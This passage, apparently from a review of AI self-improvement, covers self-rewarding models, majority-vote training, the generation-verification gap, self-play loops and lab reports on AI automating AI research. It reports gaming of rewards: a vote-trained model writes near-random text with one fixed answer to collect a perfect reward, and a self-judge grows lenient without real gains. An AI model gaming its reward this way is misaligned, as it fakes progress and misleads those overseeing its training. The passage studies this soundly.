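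In half the sequences, DeVilling added one outside check, such as a single calculation, at the third round. The amount of text that changed then rose by 28%. Chen and colleagues describe this in their survey as restoring forward movement, but the new text may be better or worse than what it replaced.

These results come from models that had little or no training in checking their work. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from unaided revision, especially on complex tasks, although revision with outside sources was more stable. A critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, finds that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. R1-Zero is an example of large-scale fine-tuning that taught a model to recheck its work, though the rewards came from answer keys.

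### Self-rewarding language models

A model's grades can also serve as training rewards. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to general requests and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. In each round that followed, the model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new requests and graded every answer from 0 to 5, three times to reduce noise. Training then made the answer with the highest average grade more likely and the one with the lowest less likely.

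| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Length of answers, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School word problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The second row is the most interesting, because the model became a slightly better judge without more grading examples. A better judge could produce better training data in the next round, which would make the loop recursive. But the improvement was only three points over two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues expect it to level off.

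The first row is harder to interpret because model judges often rate longer answers higher. Length probably does not explain the whole improvement, since the researchers also preferred the later versions in blind comparisons on 50 requests. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, perhaps partly because the grading instructions award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not for correctness. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that existing methods of this kind perform poorly in mathematics.

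### Majority votes as rewards

A model can grade its own answers to a math problem by solving the problem many times and using the most common final answer as the answer key. This often works because there are many ways to go wrong, so wrong answers are less likely to match each other than right ones.

Suppose a model practises on two problems:

| | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | After long training on votes |
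|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 40% | 15% | 100% right |
| Problem B | 30% | 45% | 0% right |

With enough attempts, the vote almost always picks the right answer to A and the wrong answer to B. Average accuracy still rises, from 35% to 50%, but the model loses its ability to solve B. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. If a model learned each problem separately, its accuracy could not rise above the share of problems on which its most common answer was right at the start. It can do better only if practice on some problems helps with others.

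Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers per problem. They used three separate collections of problems and tested the models on contests not among them. At its best, vote training roughly doubled the starting accuracy with every collection, and with two of them it matched training on the true answers. Some of this gain may not depend on the votes, since models in this family can improve even with random rewards.

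The third collection, DAPO, holds about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy rose as fast as with true answers for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving gradually. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, because the model had begun to write an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. If all 32 answers agree, all 32 earn the reward, so a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score without doing any mathematics.

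The collapse looked different in the experiments in *Co-rewarding* (2025), where vote-trained models kept their reasoning largely intact but inserted a consistent wrong answer at the end. Their performance on other tasks changed little.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, to find the point at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
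- **Fixing the key.** The starting model voted on every problem once, and training used those votes throughout. The results were about as good as with updated votes, and training was more stable.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most. The model was still improving after three passes, and it reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on all the problems with true answers.

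The fixed answer key contains just as many wrong answers at the start, but the model cannot change it by changing its behaviour. The model can earn the reward only by giving the answers an earlier version of it usually gave, and those answers depend on the problem.

### The generation-verification gap

Majority voting and self-grading both try to use a difference between how well a model recognises good answers and how well it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the generation-verification gap. If a model accepts or rejects each of its answers, the gap is

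gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers.

Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the model accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gap is positive only if a is larger than b, the same condition given for any checker in the first section. It is zero if the model is always right or never right, because filtering then cannot change the share of right answers.

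Under this formula, a model can have a positive gap even if it judges answers less accurately than it produces them, although people often summarise the idea by saying that it must be better at judging than at answering. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 90% of the time, yet 99.4% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepted every answer, its verdicts would be correct 95% of the time, but the gap would be zero.

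This also helps explain why filtering can work when revision fails. If a filter wrongly rejects a correct answer, there are usually others, whereas a bad revision replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models answer each question 128 times and grade every answer. On school word problems and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap if they wrote out their reasons before grading. Some models with as many as 32 billion parameters had no gap when they only labelled answers correct or incorrect. Most models could not improve themselves on factual questions, or on problems that exceeded their ability to reason or plan.

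In mathematics, with a suitable grading method, the gap as a share of the improvement still possible grew with the computing power used to train the model. It also grew when a stronger model did the grading and shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers. So the gap closes unless the grading improves as fast as the answers do. When Song and colleagues ran the loop repeatedly, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds. Larger models did not take longer to reach zero, and the variety of their answers also declined.

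For facts, the gap between recognising a correct answer and supplying it depends on how often the model has seen the fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise true statements before they could supply the answers, and the gap usually closed as training continued. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to supply the answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

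Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern. The models could neither state nor verify most winning lottery numbers, which few pages mention, but did much better on recent share prices and basketball scores. The gap between stating and verifying was largest for facts between the two extremes. A model can therefore gain something by checking facts it half knows, but little by checking those it knows well or has hardly seen.

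Davidson and colleagues also found that after they taught the models a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. Training text rarely says that an old fact no longer holds, so a model that filters its own statements may let outdated ones through.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

The loops described so far need to be given problems, even if they do not need the answers. Two systems from 2025 removed this requirement by having a model both propose and solve the problems. Both start from a language model already trained on human text, so only the practice problems are new.

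In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the problems concern computer programs. For example, the proposer might write a short program and an input, then ask what the program will print. A code runner executes the program, and the solver earns a reward if it predicted the output correctly. A problem may be pointless, but its answer key is right because the code runner computes it. The models used no collected problems, whereas others in the comparison had trained on up to 484,000.

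R-Zero has no code runner. According to Wang and colleagues, its solver answers each new problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the key. If p is the share of answers that agree with the key, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

| Answers out of 10 that agree with the key | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

The proposer therefore receives the highest reward for problems on which the solver's answers are split. This suits the solver's training algorithm, GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. Before training the solver, the system also discards problems for which p is far from one half.

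These are also the problems for which the answer key is least reliable. Suppose five of ten answers to a problem are 12, four are 15 and one is 20. The proposer earns the full reward, and the solver learns to answer 12, the most common answer. If just one of the five had been 15, the solver would have learned to answer 15. Shafayat and colleagues got the most stable training by keeping problems on which the model mostly agreed with itself, but R-Zero discards these because they teach the solver too little. A loop that relies on votes therefore has to compromise between stable training and problems that teach the solver enough. Absolute Zero does not, because a program's output is just as certain when the solver finds it hard to predict.

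Chen and colleagues report that these loops work very well when a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving. In tests by Wang and colleagues, R-Zero improved for several rounds without such a check, but its accuracy later fell.

### Why these loops stall, and what prolongs them

Once a proposer finds a type of problem on which the solver's answers are split, it can keep earning its reward by producing variations that teach the solver nothing new. R-Zero guards against this by grouping similarly worded problems in each batch and reducing the reward in proportion to the size of the group. If near-copies of one problem make up a quarter of a batch, each receives a quarter of the maximum penalty. But problems that need the same method can still avoid the penalty if their wording differs enough. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 research in which proposers still settled on a narrow range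 of problems that earned the reward, which left the solver with too little variety.

The judge can also become more lenient. In a self-play study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe in their audit, the model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but their accuracy on a hidden test did not change. A judge that accepts more right answers and more wrong ones can end up with no difference between a and b in the formula above, even though the loop appears to make steady progress.

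Other researchers trace the problem to confident mistakes. If a reward depends on confidence, the errors that a model is surest of receive the largest rewards, so training strengthens them first. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop and attribute it to the same weights producing both the answers and the grades. A correct answer key does not fully solve the problem, since the 15-round run with true answers also declined.

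Several methods aim to keep such loops going for longer:

- **Controlling what enters the training data and what anchors the reward.** A study in Chen and colleagues' survey treats these as separate requirements and argues that collapse is the normal outcome if either fails.
- **Having different models grade one another.** Separate groups of models are less likely to share the same errors than a model and its own judge, though models with similar training may still do so.
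- **Giving more weight to new material.** Besides deciding when to stop, Wang and colleagues' ATRI adjusts the training within each round. Problems and answers that its small model finds no harder to predict than the previous round's average get a weight of zero, and the rest count more the harder they are to predict.
- **Training the judge.** A 2026 method, Self-Trained Verification, makes the judge itself the main target of self-improvement. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this escapes the circularity or only moves it to the judge's own training.

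There is also evidence that self-grading can help without any of these additions. The survey describes Self-Verified Distillation, which started with unlabelled questions and improved a model in mathematics, science and programming by using the model's own verdicts to filter its answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), which examines when majority votes can replace true answers, describes the conditions for success as still unsettled.

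### Ranking the signals

The ranking of signals in Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey has four levels. The examples in the last column come from this and earlier sections:

| Signal | Main weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and other formal verifiers | They apply to few tasks | AlphaProof, STP |
| Tests, compilers and benchmarks | A wrong program can pass | The Darwin Gödel Machine, Absolute Zero |
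| Learned judges | They are only as good as the judge's own ability, and training can exploit their errors | Self-rewarding models |
| A model's own confidence or agreement with itself | A model can be consistently wrong | Majority-vote training, R-Zero |

The survey calls the match between this order and the strength of demonstrated self-improvement "a qualitative pattern" rather than a measured law. It could not have measured such a law because it sorted papers mainly by applying rules to their titles and abstracts, and it did not compare gains on a common scale.

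The order could also partly reflect the tasks. Proof checkers work in mathematics, where problems are precise and a computer can attempt millions of them, so loops might improve faster there even with a slightly worse checker. Shafayat and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the model and the problems the same and changing only the signal, using either votes or true answers. Both signals worked about equally well at first, but on the hardest collection of problems only the true answers kept working.

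A signal's rank does not determine how a particular run will turn out. Lin's models collapsed with tests as the checker, while voting, which is in the bottom row, stayed stable when the votes were fixed in advance. Most practical loops can also combine signals, for instance by learning from votes and using a few true answers to decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has established how little outside checking is enough. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, true answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find the best stopping point, but they could not make the model improve beyond it.

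## AI systems that do AI research: what the laboratories report

AI laboratories improve their models by changing code and training data, running experiments and keeping the changes that work. People are part of this self-improvement loop, but the laboratories' own models do a growing share of the work. The loop is recursive if each new model speeds up the development of the next. Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories. Many of their figures show how much work the models do, which is easier to measure than how much faster the models improve as a result.

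### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That percentage probably understates Claude's share, because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by people. But the figure does not show who decided what the code should do or whether the code improved the next model.

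The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

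Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. If nobody would otherwise have made the fixes, they improved the software but did not bring the next model four years closer.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same programming task, which allows a fair comparison between models. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the size of the speed-up depends on how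 inefficient the starting code is, and code that engineers have already tuned has less room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

A fourth result comes from a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The measure of success is

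share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had about ten times as much working time. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that a loop testing many ideas against one score favours ideas that suit that particular set-up, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents suited the 50 tasks in its search.

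Deciding what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more than half the time overall only if over two thirds of researchers' decisions were detours.

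### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that the company's agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do.

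In November OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take a few hours. People have to find and deal with the failures, so three days of agent work may be worth much less than three days of a researcher's. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

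Google's reported savings from AlphaEvolve, of 1% or less, are much smaller than the figures above. But they measure results, whereas lines of code and days of agent work measure activity.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. It draws on eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews with staff, and internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use.

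The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

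A faster pace is evidence of a recursive loop only if AI caused it. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore have a published estimate of the acceleration but cannot check the argument linking it to a self-improvement loop.

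A company's redacted material may contain a higher estimate of AI's effect on research speed than the one it publishes. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor of two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

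### Longer tasks and faster engineering

METR also tests public models on fixed tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

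Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller experiment, a pilot that measured how much a newer model helps its users. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

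This comes close to the swap test described in the section on AlphaEvolve, and it shows that the later model was more useful for this task. It compares two models, so it does not measure how much either helps compared with working alone. The task was also limited to engineering with a clear score.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

Once a model can write the code for an experiment, its value as a researcher depends on which experiments it chooses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

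The benchmark has eight tasks, whose details are secret to keep solutions out of training data. A published example that is not part of the test illustrates their difficulty. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages from Chinese to Zulu. The goal is for a small model trained on the chosen text to predict high-quality text in all nine languages as accurately as possible. The Researcher can drop or repeat pages and decide how to divide the token budget between languages.

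Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

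Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results shows no such acceleration and doubles about every 14.6 months. The two measures can diverge because gains often shrink towards the end of a run. If an expert's last ten hours bring only a slight improvement, a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

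Two further tests suggest where the models are weaker:

- **Without a given score.** On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the validation data, so the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. The multipliers of two Claude models fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 and from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops were not statistically significant.
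- **New ideas.** A model sorted 540 of the final submissions by originality. Many combined known methods, and some changed a known method, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may simply not need such ideas, or may be too short to produce them.

In a longer project, the models could also mistake luck for progress, as happened in the loop with 99 useless edits. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

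### TASTE: judging proposals

TasteVal gives each Researcher a problem to work on, but a laboratory has to decide which problems are worth the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgement with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong opinions.

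Other researchers would agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because nobody carried out the projects to see which ones succeeded. Models may improve slowly at judging research directions partly because the results are hard to check. A program can run a training script thousands of times and measure its speed, but finding out whether a research direction was worthwhile can take months and may never give a clear answer.

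### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of those days of work ten times as fast. The project now takes 9 days for that part and 10 days for the rest, or 19 in total. Overall it is only 5.3 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole becomes faster by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after a similar limit on the speed of computers. The table shows how many times faster the whole project becomes:

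| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises that figure to 9.2, and so does extending it to 99% of the work at the original tenfold speed. Large gains therefore require both faster AI and automation of the last few per cent of the work.

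Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and that employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. The company has begun to automate review with a Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### When the gains would compound

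A laboratory that works faster may still not keep accelerating, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last. Suppose every extra ECI point takes eᵃ times as much research as the previous point, while each point makes AI research eᵇ times as productive. If the number of people and chips stays the same, then

time for the next point = time for the last point × e^(a − b).

If b is greater than a, each point takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates by itself. If b is smaller, progress slows down unless the laboratory adds people or chips. The threshold at b = a corresponds to g = 1 in the first section.

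Jaffe and Sherburn cite an economic study by Cunningham and colleagues that puts the threshold at 0.154 per ECI point and the actual effect of AI at about 0.09. In this simplified model, each point then requires about 17% more research than the last but makes research only 9% more productive. If the first point takes a month, later points take:

| Value of b | After 10 points | After 20 points |
|---|---|---|
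| 0.09 (the estimate) | 1.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.154 (the threshold) | 1 month | 1 month |
| 0.20 (made up for comparison) | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |

Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate on reported productivity gains and did not include the gains from choosing better experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn add. On TasteVal the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 ECI points, a growth rate of ln 2/4.6, or 0.151 per point. This is just below the threshold, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes to experiments AI directs.

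Whether progress sustains itself then depends on how much each point improves the AI researchers' other work. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3, and Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that it must exceed about 0.21. Their calculation assumes that AI runs the entire laboratory and that the trend from eight small tasks holds for research on the largest models. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, only returns in the upper half of the range are enough. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the spending, no return in the range is enough.

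### Is computing power for experiments the limit?

Experiments need chips, and faster researchers do not bring more chips with them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of software research ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same chips, ten times as much labour makes this research only 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula puts no ceiling on the speedup, because extra thought can always partly make up for missing experiments.

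Cotra uses the model to work out how much AI must be helping if the overall pace of progress has doubled. If better software and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and training compute is still growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, the labour figure today might be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The match gives the model some support, but both numbers are rough, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

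Whether the formula or a hard ceiling describes research better depends on how far good judgement can replace experiments. A compute multiplier of 2.3 means that on TasteVal's tasks, choosing better experiments helps as much as having 2.3 times the chip time. Predicting results without running the experiment would save even more compute. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

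Giving the Researcher more time to think had a less certain effect. A version of Opus 5.0 that kept thinking while experiments ran used its chip-hours 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% greater total cost, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18.

All these experiments fitted on one chip, but some questions about large models may need large experiments, however good the researcher is. The method that recovered 97% of the gap, for example, worked on small models but did not carry over cleanly to production scale. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed the supply of chips.

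### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

METR's assessment led forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely discussed AI 2027 scenario, to change their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only an even chance of one before 2029.

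They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

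Lifland and colleagues infer the figure of 1.7 from METR's assessment. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. The full model had also just failed a test, since in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. The model underestimated the speedup, which supports shorter timelines, but such an error over three months also gives reason to doubt its forecast for the next twelve. The forecasters considered several explanations for the error and reached no strong conclusion.

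Other evidence supports a slower forecast. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. The results from public models alone are also consistent with a single jump from Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress, though Mowshowitz thinks the results from unreleased models rule this out. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that it was unsurprising that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed to understand how they perform on such tasks.

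The deeper disagreement is about how much AI progress depends on rare new ideas. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI could speed up most of the work without learning to choose good research directions. The company also describes a possible future in which progress levels off until someone finds another such idea. It considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving yet.
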